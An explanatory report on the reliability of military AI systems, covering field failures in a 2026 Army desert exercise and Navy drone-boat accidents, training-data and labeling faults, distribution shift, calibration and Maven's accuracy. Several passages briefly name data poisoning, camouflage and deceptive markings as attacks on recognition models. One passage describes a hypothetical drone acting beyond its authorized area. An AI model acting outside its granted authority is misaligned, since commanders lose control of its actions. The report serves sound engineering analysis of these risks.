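# How military AI systems fail: data faults, human-machine faults and deliberate attacks as threats to mission completion

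## Mission reliability and the sources of failure

Reliability engineering studies whether a system keeps working for as long as its users need it. Armed forces apply it to trucks, radios and missiles, and increasingly to systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as drones that follow a target on their own, boats that steer without a crew, and software that marks enemy vehicles on a commander's map. The central quantity is mission reliability, the probability that a system completes a stated mission under stated conditions without a failure that stops it. CSIAC, a US Defense Department information center for cybersecurity and software, uses nearly the same definition in its announcement of a webinar on the reliability of AI products.

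A *fault* is a defect or wrong condition in a part, dataset, procedure or interface that can lead to a failure. A *failure* is the event in which the system does not do what the mission requires, and a *failure mode* is one specific way that can happen. For example, a drone sent to photograph a bridge may have a cracked solder joint in its camera. The crack is a fault, and it may have no effect for months. The failure occurs when the joint opens in flight and the video cuts out. The failure mode is loss of video, which a jammed radio link or a flat battery can also cause, so a mechanic who knows only the failure mode does not yet know what to repair.

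The last basic term, the *operating envelope*, means the conditions of terrain, weather, targets, users and enemy action that a reliability claim covers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that such a claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an envelope and evidence, and that the evidence stops being valid once the conditions or the configuration change materially. Suppose a vehicle recognizer is right on 95 percent of its test images, of which 90 percent show desert and the rest forest. It could reach that average with 99 percent accuracy in the desert and 59 percent in forest, and a brigade using it in a forest would then get the lower accuracy.

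### Learned models and written software

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from data. In hand-written software, a programmer states the rule, such as shutting down a motor if it passes 80 degrees. Nobody has managed to write such a rule for recognizing a tank from any angle in any light. Developers instead run labeled pictures through a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. They measure how far the outputs are from the labels, change the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat until the error stops falling. Reviewers can't read the resulting numbers the way they read code.

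An engineer can fix a wrong rule in written software by correcting the line that contains it, but a learned model has no such line. The usual remedy is to train it further on new examples, which can also change its answers to inputs it previously handled correctly. A learned model will also typically return an answer, with no error message, for a picture unlike anything in its training data.

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, count the training data as part of the operating environment, alongside temperature, humidity and vibration. On their account, an object missing from the training set lies outside the intended environment, just as a temperature above the rated maximum does for a circuit board. In practice, it is harder to detect that an object is unfamiliar than to detect excess heat, which a thermometer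 can measure.

### The exponential formula and its limits

The standard starting point for calculating reliability is a short formula:

R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

In the formula R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF), t is the length of the mission and R(t) is the probability that the system runs for that long without a failure. MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the total operating hours of a group of systems divided by the number of failures in those hours. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. With an MTBF of 50 hours and a mission of 4 hours, t / MTBF is 0.08 and exp(−0.08) is 0.923, so the system completes about 92 percent of such missions. For an 8-hour mission, the figure is 85 percent. Completing 99 percent of 4-hour missions would require an MTBF of about 400 hours. The MTBF is not a guaranteed life, since only 37 percent of systems with an MTBF of 50 hours would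 run for 50 hours without a failure.

The formula assumes that a working system is equally likely to fail in any minute of its life. With an MTBF of 50 hours, that chance is 1 in 3,000 per minute. The chance of surviving all 240 minutes of a 4-hour mission is then 2,999/3,000 raised to the power of 240, which gives the same 0.923 as before. In real equipment, the chance of failure changes over time. New units fail early from manufacturing defects, and old ones wear out. Some faults build up within a single flight, as when a hovering drone gets steadily hotter. An MTBF measured on a test range with mild conditions is also a poor guide to reliability in a desert.

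Hours may be the wrong measure for software. Hong and colleagues suggest instead counting how many times a system calls its algorithm, or how many miles a driverless vehicle covers.

A more serious problem is that mean time between failures (MTBF) counts only breakdowns, and a mission can fail without one. An armed drone might fly for 4 hours with every part working and then strike a tractor because its recognition model labeled the tractor a rocket launcher. The mission has failed, but the maintenance log shows 4 more hours without a breakdown, so the calculated MTBF rises. Every drone in the fleet with the same model would probably mislabel the same tractor from the same angle, whereas a random breakdown affects only one drone.

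Pan and colleagues describe a failure that is harder to notice. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and performs the wrong maintenance, although no single component appears to have failed. They conclude that a definition of failure has to cover both wrong outcomes and unacceptable conduct in reaching an outcome, such as unauthorized action or unsafe use of a tool.

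### Heat, batteries and radio links in the Mojave

Military equipment failed in many ways before it contained learned models. CSIAC sorts these traditional failure modes into hardware, software and human-systems integration (the fit between a machine and the people who run it). CSIAC describes them as generally well understood and says they can be corrected early in design. Two recent American cases suggest that these failures still occur in fielded equipment despite being well understood.

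Project Convergence Capstone 6 was a U.S. Army exercise held at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert from July 20 to 29, 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026) reported that nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allies took part, evaluating more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. The main one was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype that connects radios, computers, data and applications, some of them with AI, so that commanders at every level share one picture of the battlefield. An American cavalry regiment played the enemy and was free to maneuver and jam signals.

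Shortly before the exercise began, Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry told Breaking Defense (2026) that the site had just reached 106 degrees Fahrenheit (41°C) and that the Army wanted to see how the prototype would cope. Some of the ground terminals for Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service, then overheated and passed less data. According to Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026), soldiers draped wet T-shirts over the antennas, and the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, said that this cooled some of them enough to function. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), a Russian summary of reports in The Wall Street Journal and Defense News, also describes overheated servers and drained or broken batteries, but reports that the wet T-shirts did not help. Ellis's account carries more weight on that point because he was there,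 though the T-shirts may well have worked on some devices and not on others.

The Army chose the commercial terminals over hardened military ones because they were cheaper and faster to deliver. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, one of the officials in charge, told Breaking Defense that the Army knew beforehand that the commercial equipment had limitations and would rather try simple field remedies than pay four times as much. That trade is defensible, but it shifts part of the reliability burden from the device to the soldier, who now has to carry ice water and watch the antenna.

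Heat also grounded aircraft. In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), an infantryman, Sgt. Ramontez Bennett, said that Anduril's exploding drone, the Bolt-M, came closer to overheating the longer it hovered in search of a target. The chance of failure therefore rises during the flight, and the exponential formula would mislead anyone using it to plan a long search. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was speeding up changes to procedures, software and cooling. Another drone, the hybrid-electric Perimeter 8, was water-cooled and flew by day and night.

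Batteries limited missions even when they worked. The scouts had eleven for one of their small drones, the Neros Archer, but carrying them all up to an observation post was exhausting, so they settled on two. Each battery left behind reduces the mission's flight time, and this loss does not appear in any failure log. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which relays the Wall Street Journal report, describes a crew that waited for a Theiss UAV Solutions drone's battery to charge, then took another ten minutes to launch it. Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of that size in under a minute.

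Radio links failed when rock blocked the signal. When a ridge came between the drone and the antenna, the scouts sometimes had to carry the antenna uphill to regain contact, which could reveal their position. Simulated enemy jamming disturbed the video until the operators flew higher. But a Shadow drone kept its connection through an attempt to disrupt its frequencies, Hürriyet Daily News reported, and the scouts told DefenseScoop that they had not had a crash at Fort Irwin since they began using the tripod-mounted antenna.

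Some of the problems were in software and in the connections between systems. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that, according to soldiers, certain applications did not display all the data they needed and equipment lost its connection fairly often. Anduril said that its Bolt-M drones were connected to the command network, but no soldier whom DefenseScoop interviewed could confirm this. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a case in which a control worked as intended. During recent testing, monitoring tools flagged unusual behavior in an application and quarantined the application while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it.

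Many other things also worked. In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), Ellis highlighted the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions, which he said let the division fire and maneuver faster. Soldiers at the lowest levels also found the live location tracking useful. Military officials said the data tools cut the time for planning missions and briefing units by two thirds, according to an account relayed by Sky News Arabia, and the Starlink service that overheated also improved contact between soldiers and operations centers. One lieutenant, down to a single armored vehicle and a few soldiers on foot, used a drone to destroy enemy vehicles in the simulated battle without exposing his position.

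The Army's own account, *Army leaders* (DVIDS, 2026), declared NGC2 ready to scale, and Ellis called it "functional but not optimized." Fielding went ahead, and in September *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a large formation in Texas was replacing its older network with the prototype.

The published accounts do not include the number of flights, operating hours or failures, so nobody outside the Army can calculate the equipment's MTBF from them. The Army's test command told DefenseScoop in August that it had no results to share yet. The accounts combine favorable figures from officials who had a program to defend with unfavorable anecdotes from journalists who had reason to look for trouble.

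The causes of failure are also uncertain. The Army kept company representatives out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without contractor support. One soldier reported that the Rogue 1 drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second delay. Its maker, Teledyne FLIR, called the delay "suspect" and pointed to how little training the operators had received. Without the logs, an outsider cannot tell whether the drone was slow or its users lacked practice.

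The exercise also did little to test the AI itself. Soldiers ran the drones for short periods without making full use of the autonomous functions, according to Sky News Arabia, and they picked out targets themselves from the video. Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish summary of the American coverage, likewise describes soldiers who still had to control flights and recover lost links. Another reason for the lack of reports about wrong answers from software is that they are harder to notice than a drone that overheats and comes down in front of its crew. A wrong label on a map looks like a right one until somebody checks it against the ground.

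### Two drone-boat accidents

In the second case, on June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a spokesperson for the Navy command in charge said the preliminary finding was that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the vessel's engine. The spokesperson did not respond when the outlet asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused the command.

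The origin of the command is unresolved, but it matters less for prevention than for blame. A cut-off switch that isolates the engine during towing would have blocked the command regardless of its source. The Navy halted the activity for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures.

A few weeks later, in another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials worked on what Reuters described in August 2025 as a software glitch, a second drone boat ran into its side. One boat came from Saronic and the other from its competitor BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) described footage obtained by Reuters in which the moving boat came in at high speed, hit a wave, rode over the motionless boat's foredeck and appeared to continue on its course.

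The stall alone would have been an ordinary failure of one boat. It led to a collision because neither the second boat's own sensors nor a person with authority to halt the test stopped that boat. The video does not show whether the second boat had any obstacle avoidance switched on.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents were caused by software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Integration faults often involve such breakdowns. For example, one company's software may run the engine and rudder while another's plans the route and sends commands. Each can pass its own tests, but the boat can still malfunction if the planner's messages stop arriving and the companies have made different assumptions about what it should do next, such as hold its speed or shut down. The source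 did not describe the fault in this much detail.

This explanation comes from one anonymous person. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of autonomy software, according to two other people. L3Harris would not discuss the contract, but an executive said that the company stands behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The pause followed an accident and may reflect a suspected cause or simple caution, but no public document shows which.

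### The sources that machine learning adds

Software glitches, confusing interfaces and operator mistakes can occur without any machine learning. Learned models add further sources of failure. CSIAC names four: model robustness, the data pipeline, human-machine teaming and adversarial attack. Analysts at the Army's DEVCOM Analysis Center, which serves as the Army's Center for Reliability Growth, work with much the same concerns. Bond (2025), in *DEVCOM Analysis Center*, reported their field examples and the two tools they built from those examples, a wheel of 31 failure modes and a scorecard for developers.

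Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers when its inputs vary. The center's engineers worry that a driverless ground vehicle could mistake leaves for an obstacle as serious as a tree and leave its route unnecessarily. They also report that models sometimes misclassify partly hidden objects and that robotic dogs have difficulty in tall grass. The dog's motors and sensors may be working, but its builders prepared it for ground where its feet land on the surface its sensors detect, which doesn't happen in tall grass.

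The data pipeline runs from collecting and labeling data, through training, to the sensor feeds and databases used during a mission. A fault anywhere along it can cause a sound model to produce a wrong answer. Someone may label a civilian truck as military before training, or a dusty lens may blur the picture years later. Hong and colleagues list noisy data, contaminated data and faulty sensors among the causes of failure in AI software.

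Human-machine teaming covers the handover of information and decisions between operator and system. According to the Army engineers, poor teaming can degrade both the AI's performance and the user's awareness of what is going on. An operator who has stopped watching cannot catch the machine's errors, and one who distrusts the machine may override a correct answer.

Attacks are deliberate, unlike faults such as dust on a lens. Bond mentions model poisoning, hacking, camouflage that defeats detection algorithms, and deceptive road markings that send a vehicle the wrong way. An enemy can wait until a failure would do the most harm, then use the same trick on every vehicle of that type. A failure rate measured in testing without attacks therefore cannot be used to estimate the failure rate under attack.

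Bond's examples are engineers' concerns and observations. They don't include failure rates, and some are hypothetical. Civilian records partly support them. Hong and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, and found that 72 of its 126 incidents related to reliability and that 29 of those 72 involved deaths or injuries. Typical causes included prediction errors, poor data, biased models and adversarial attacks. Because news outlets favor dramatic events, these numbers show that such failures happen outside the laboratory, but not how often.

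Hong and colleagues also regard hardware reliability as generally well studied and expect most of the new difficulties to come from software. The reports from the Mojave are compatible with this view, even though nearly all of them describe problems with heat and batteries. Engineers know how to test a battery at 43°C, but someone still has to specify the test, pay for it and accept a heavier or more expensive product. For learned models, the test methods themselves are still unsettled.

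Other researchers divide the field differently. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels according to where in the system they appear:

| Level | What fails | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model, its data or its supporting software | Wrong prediction, changed data, slow response |
| Operational loop | The cycle of sensing, deciding and acting | Wrong tool, skipped check, late call for human help |
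| Agentic conduct | The system's respect for the limits on its authority | Unauthorized action, breach of privacy |
| Network and governance | Groups of systems, and the rules over them | Cascading errors, systems that fail together |

The Army divides failures by origin, which helps in deciding whether to send a data engineer, a trainer or a security team. A single fault can involve several of the four categories, so a planner cannot treat them as separate risks and multiply them together. Poisoned training data, for example, is both an attack and a data fault, and it results in a model that lacks robustness. Pan and colleagues accept the same overlap in their scheme, where a severe incident may span all four levels.

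Their third level has no clear counterpart in the Army's list. For example, a drone could correctly identify an enemy vehicle but destroy it two kilometers outside the area its commander had authorized, even though the model and data were sound, no enemy interfered, and the operator had set the boundary properly. The commander would certainly count this as a failure, but it does not clearly fit any of the analysts' four sources. Such failures matter more as developers give systems freedom to choose their own actions. Pan and colleagues propose to contain them with permissions and independent checks that the system cannot waive, much as an organization would restrict an untrusted account on its network.

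## Faults in training data and in the models built from it

A drone can stay inside its authorized area, with every part working, and still attack the wrong vehicle because its model learned from faulty data. Developers build a target-recognition model by collecting images, selecting the ones to use, labeling the objects in them, splitting them into a training set and a test set, training the model, and choosing the threshold at which it raises an alert. A mistake in collection, selection or labeling often stays hidden until the model is in use, because the test images went through the same steps as the training images.

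### Collecting and selecting images

A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known program for recognizing objects in drone and satellite images. Armed forces rarely have that many images of the objects they most want to find. Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to photograph from many angles than the pedestrians a carmaker films, as Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out. The available images are often of one kind, such as overhead views, because other views had no use on the battlefield. The Pentagon also often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers don't secure the rights, according to War on the Rocks.

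Combat also destroys potential training data. When a drone explodes or crashes behind enemy lines, its memory card is lost. The operator may have a recording of the video feed, but it stops when jamming cuts the link, which is often the moment a developer most needs to see. Suppose 100 drones fly, 30 of them through heavy jamming, and 20 of those 30 crash while the rest return. The archive then holds 80 full records, and only 10 of them, or 12.5 percent, show jamming, although it affected 30 percent of the missions. A model trained on that archive gets too few examples of the conditions that make drones crash.

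Selection can skew the data further. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, matched color and infrared images of the same scenes and discarded the pairs that their software could not align (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*). Most of the discarded pairs had a dark color image. The rule was sensible, but it left fewer dark scenes than the cameras had recorded, and soldiers need infrared most in the dark.

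### Labeling

An annotator draws a box around each object and assigns it a class, such as truck or tank. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, has planned to spend more than $700 million on this labeling, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

Annotators don't always follow the same rules. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center reviewed nine public datasets of infrared drone images in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*. In some, the bounding boxes fit tightly around the drone's body, while in others they include the arms and the blurred propellers. Some datasets leave out drones that are partly hidden or hard to see. The review also found unlabeled drones and boxes that barely touched the drone.

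Misplaced boxes do the most damage when objects are small. Evaluators commonly divide the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes by the total area they cover, and count a detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose a drone is 10 pixels wide and 10 pixels high, and its label is 3 pixels too far to the right and 3 pixels too low. If a model locates the drone perfectly, the shared area is 7 × 7 = 49 pixels and the total is 100 + 100 − 49 = 151, so the score is 0.32 and the detection counts as wrong. With the same labelling error on a vehicle 100 pixels wide and high, a perfect detection scores 0.89 and still counts as correct.

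Annotators can also assign the wrong class, and consistent errors are worse than random ones. If annotators choose the wrong class at random in 5 percent of cases, the errors partly cancel out in training, though even a perfect model would then score only 95 percent on a test set labelled the same way. If all the annotators think that trucks with canvas covers are military, the model will learn the same mistake. The test labels contain it too, so the score stays high, and the fault appears only in use, when the model flags farm trucks as military. An enemy with access to the data could plant such errors. A correct label can also go out of date. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school in Minab, Iran, that a Tomahawk missile struck in 2026 had stood inside a military compound until a wall separated the two some time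 between 2013 and 2016.

### Splitting the images

Developers test a model on images held back from training. If they pick those images at random from a video, many will be nearly identical to training images, because at 25 frames a second each frame is almost a copy of the one before. The model can then score well by matching near-duplicates, which it won't have in the field.

Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that radar images of one vehicle from neighboring angles are also near-duplicates. The remedy is to put all the images from each video, site or vehicle in either the training set or the test set, as Lenhard and colleagues did with their recording sequences. This usually lowers the test score but makes it a better guide to performance in the field.

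### Training and incidental cues

Training reduces the average error over the training set, so rare conditions have little influence on the model. If 1 percent of the images show snow, a model that fails on all of them loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

A model also learns any pattern that separates the classes, whether or not it has to do with the object. If every tank in the training set stands on grass and every truck on gravel, the model can tell them apart by the ground alone. Shaya measured how much radar recognition depends on such cues by blanking out the middle of each image, vehicle included, and training a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. On MSTAR, a dataset of ten types of military vehicle that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years, the network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for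 guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle, accuracy was 63.3 percent, against 2.5 percent for guessing.

These cues fail when the location changes. Shaya trained a network on ATRNet-STAR images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in a factory area, a city and woodland. Its accuracy was 96.8 percent on new images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent in the new scenes. When Shaya blanked out everything outside a square around the vehicle in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent. A network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied even more on the background and scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes.

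Blanking out the surroundings recovered 8 of the 74 points lost, so background cues explain only part of the collapse. The square left visible was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle about 45, so roughly two thirds of the square was ground and shadow. Shaya's preprint does not establish what caused the rest of the loss. But each figure is an average over three training runs with similar results, and other researchers had reported the same reliance on the ground in MSTAR since 2004.

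Infrared video contains other false cues. Lenhard and colleagues found timestamps, crosshairs and watermarks in the images of several datasets they reviewed, and warn that a model may come to depend on these marks, which another camera won't reproduce.

### Distribution shift

The move from sandstone to a factory is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For drones and ground robots that look for landmines, *SULAND v2* (2026) lists causes including soil texture, vegetation, shadows, camera viewpoint and season, and notes that few studies test detectors under such changes. A shift can also be gradual. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a National Academies report for the Air Force, gives the examples of dirt building up on a sensor and an update to the sensor's software.

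Eker and colleagues tested how well a detector trained to find vehicles in infrared drone images worked on unfamiliar datasets. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and places boxes more accurately. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the three datasets it had trained on. It scored 50.8 on Kust4K, an unfamiliar dataset with similar views, and 25.6 on VTUAV, where the drones flew at 5 to 20 meters rather than at 40 meters or more.

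Some of that last drop occurred because VTUAV is harder. Adding real infrared images from VTUAV to the training set raised the score to 52.3, still short of 63.3. Unfamiliarity therefore accounted for about 27 of the 38 points lost.

Detectors trained on civilian images also performed poorly on military test data. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of these detectors on 3,316 frames that no outside developer had seen. The footage included T-72 tanks and other armored vehicles, with snow in Norway and some rain in France. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify the type of vehicle, but the best one reached an average precision of just under 30 percent. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage came from Norway, so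 the study can't separate the effect of camera position from that of weather. The frames also come from only 80 videos, a small sample of what an army might encounter.

A newer or larger model does not easily make up for faults in the training data. Lenhard and colleagues trained two generations of a popular detector, in several sizes, to find drones in infrared images. The choice of training data affected the results more than the model's generation or size did. Their best combination of training data and model still missed more than 40 percent of the drones. It missed more when the drones were very small, flew in front of city buildings, or were about as warm as the background.

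### Confidence and calibration

Most recognition models give a confidence score with each answer, and an operator who sees "missile launcher, 90 percent" will expect such answers to be right nine times in ten. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test in which an experimental target-recognition program was much more confident than it was accurate. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for a single surface-to-surface missile. They then gave it data from a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said, but its stated confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Defense One reported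 his account in December 2021, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the story in its news digest.

Simpson gave only round figures and didn't give the number of images. Both the angle and the number of missiles had changed, so his account doesn't show which caused the failure. Shaya tested angle separately, using radar images and the same amount of training data each time. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83 to 89 percent of the time when tested at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 percent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, to 39 percent at 30 degrees and to 26 percent at 45 degrees. A change of angle alone can therefore cause a drop as large as the one Simpson described, at least in radar images of civilian vehicles.

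The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

To calculate the ECE, an evaluator sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence. For each bin b, n_b is the number of answers, acc_b is the share that were right and conf_b is their average confidence. Σ means the sum over all bins. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and 40 with 60 percent. If 45 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that bin is 75 percent, and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.15. If 24 of the 40 are right, that bin has no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Simpson's figures, treated as a single bin, give |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65.

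A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. If half of all images contain a tank, a model that gives every image a 50 percent chance of containing one has an ECE of zero, but it doesn't help the operator tell which images do. A measured ECE also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's outputs on held-back images, but a correction that works for desert images may be wrong for forest images.

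Many classifiers also divide all of their confidence among the classes they were trained on, leaving none for "something else." Shaya tested a network that had training images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but had images of the other 10 only at an angle 45 degrees away. It recognized those 10 types 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at the test angle. It misidentified 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30 types.

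Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiment counted how often the network named the wrong vehicle and did not report its confidence. The proposed safeguard doesn't depend on confidence. Software would compare the radar's viewing angle, which is always known, with the angles in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

### Thresholds and rare targets

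In the last step, developers choose how confident the model must be before it raises an alert. A low threshold catches more targets but also causes more false alarms. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a company's October 2020 demonstration of an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the demonstration video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets.

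False alarms matter most when targets are rare. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. The model detects 90 percent of targets and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of everything else. It then gives 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only 15 percent of its alerts are right. Now suppose that new terrain lowers detection to 60 percent and doubles the false-alarm rate:

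| | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts (of 10 targets) | 9 | 6 |
| False alerts (of 990 other objects) | about 50 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 6% |

The operator in the new terrain gets almost twice as many alerts, and fewer of them are real targets. Overall accuracy hides this problem. In familiar terrain, the model classifies about 95 percent of the 1,000 objects correctly, but software that never raised an alert would classify about 99 percent correctly.

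Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed targets. If a higher threshold in the new terrain cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent and the detection rate to 50 percent, the system would produce 5 true alerts and about 10 false ones. A third of the alerts would be right, but the system would miss half the targets. That may suit a drone that can fire on its own, while a search team with time to check each alert might prefer the lower threshold.

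### Maven's accuracy

Few public figures exist on the accuracy of fielded military recognition models, and most concern Maven. Its first algorithms went to Somalia in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that special operators found the algorithms useless and disconnected them, and that more than half of the detections were wrong even after improvements.

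According to the most widely cited figure, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting, gives both numbers and adds that the training data emphasized deserts and that Maven's success rate dropped elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy* mentions difficulties in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In 2021 and 2022, the program cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

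The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret because these accounts give neither the number of images nor the false-alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate what share of Maven's alerts was correct. The comparison with people also leaves out speed. Software that finds 60 percent of the objects in every image will find more in total than analysts who would find 84 percent but have time for only a tenth of the images.

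NGA now says it has improved the accuracy of its Maven models to "meet or exceed human" performance, but gives no figures. The agency's director said in Defense One (2025) that the time between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 percent, but this measures speed, not accuracy. War on the Rocks concluded in 2026 that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap with human analysts has closed. Maven may well have improved a great deal since 2024, but there is no independent public test to confirm it.

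### Invented answers in staff work

Armed forces also use models that produce text. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how vendors advertise large language models for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining intelligence. Such a model builds its answer piece by piece from patterns in its training text, a process that does not by itself check whether a statement is true. If an officer asks about the strength of an obscure enemy battalion, the model can produce a number in the right format even if its training text includes many reports on other battalions and none on that one. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists such plausible but false output, known as hallucination, among the reasons the military's traditional readiness ratings do not suit AI.

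How often models invent answers depends heavily on the task. On HalluLens, a benchmark that measures this, leading models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and up to 94 percent of questions about things that don't exist, according to War on the Rocks. The article doesn't name the models, and the questions were not military ones, so the figures show how widely reliability can vary but don't give an error rate for any particular staff tool. A model that summarizes a document supplied by the user should invent fewer facts, but errors in the document can carry over into its answer, as with the outdated maintenance procedure that Pan and colleagues describe.

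War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. It gives no error rate for that list.

AI planning tools can also produce unworkable plans. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced 10 plans for striking a set of targets in about 8 seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce 3. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which relays a report by Breaking Defense. Finding the unworkable ones takes time, which reduces the AI's speed advantage.

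### What better data can repair

The most effective remedy in these experiments is real, correctly labeled data from the place where the model will work. Eker and colleagues compared it with cheaper substitutes. They took ordinary color images from the two unfamiliar areas and added them to the training set unchanged, in gray, or as synthetic infrared images made by a generative model. The table shows the detector's scores on real infrared images, with the best version of each method:

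| Images added to the training set | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Color | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Gray | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Synthetic infrared | 60.1 | 40.6 |
| Gray and synthetic infrared | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Gray and synthetic images together achieved 60 to 70 percent of the gain from real infrared. Much of the benefit came from showing the detector the new area's roads, buildings and viewing angles, which even gray images do. But a color photograph doesn't show which engines are warm, so the generator can only imitate heat patterns from its own training data. The method also requires labeled color images of the area, which an army may not have for territory the enemy holds.

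Synthetic data can also make a model worse. One image generator sometimes moved vehicles within the picture without moving their labels. Adding its images to the training data lowered the score by 4.5 points on both datasets.

Retraining a model to fix one weakness can create another. Liezenga and colleagues trained their detectors further on civilian drone images, which improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. In the TNO experiments, performance on the original datasets hardly changed. A likely reason is that Eker and colleagues added the new images to the old training set, whereas Liezenga and colleagues continued training on the drone images alone.

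Developers may not need to fully label every new area. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) adapted detectors to new areas with less detailed labels in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Research Laboratory. They report gains of 4 to 23 percent in average precision over training on the original area alone. Such repairs can begin only after someone notices that performance in service has drifted.

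*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that radar developers often have to rely on simulation, and that models trained only on simulated images do poorly on real ones. It proposes pooling images from two simulators that work on different principles, which together may cover more of what a real radar records. The paper tests its models on MSTAR, but the shared background that inflates other MSTAR scores should matter less here because the simulated training images do not come from the same ground as the test images.

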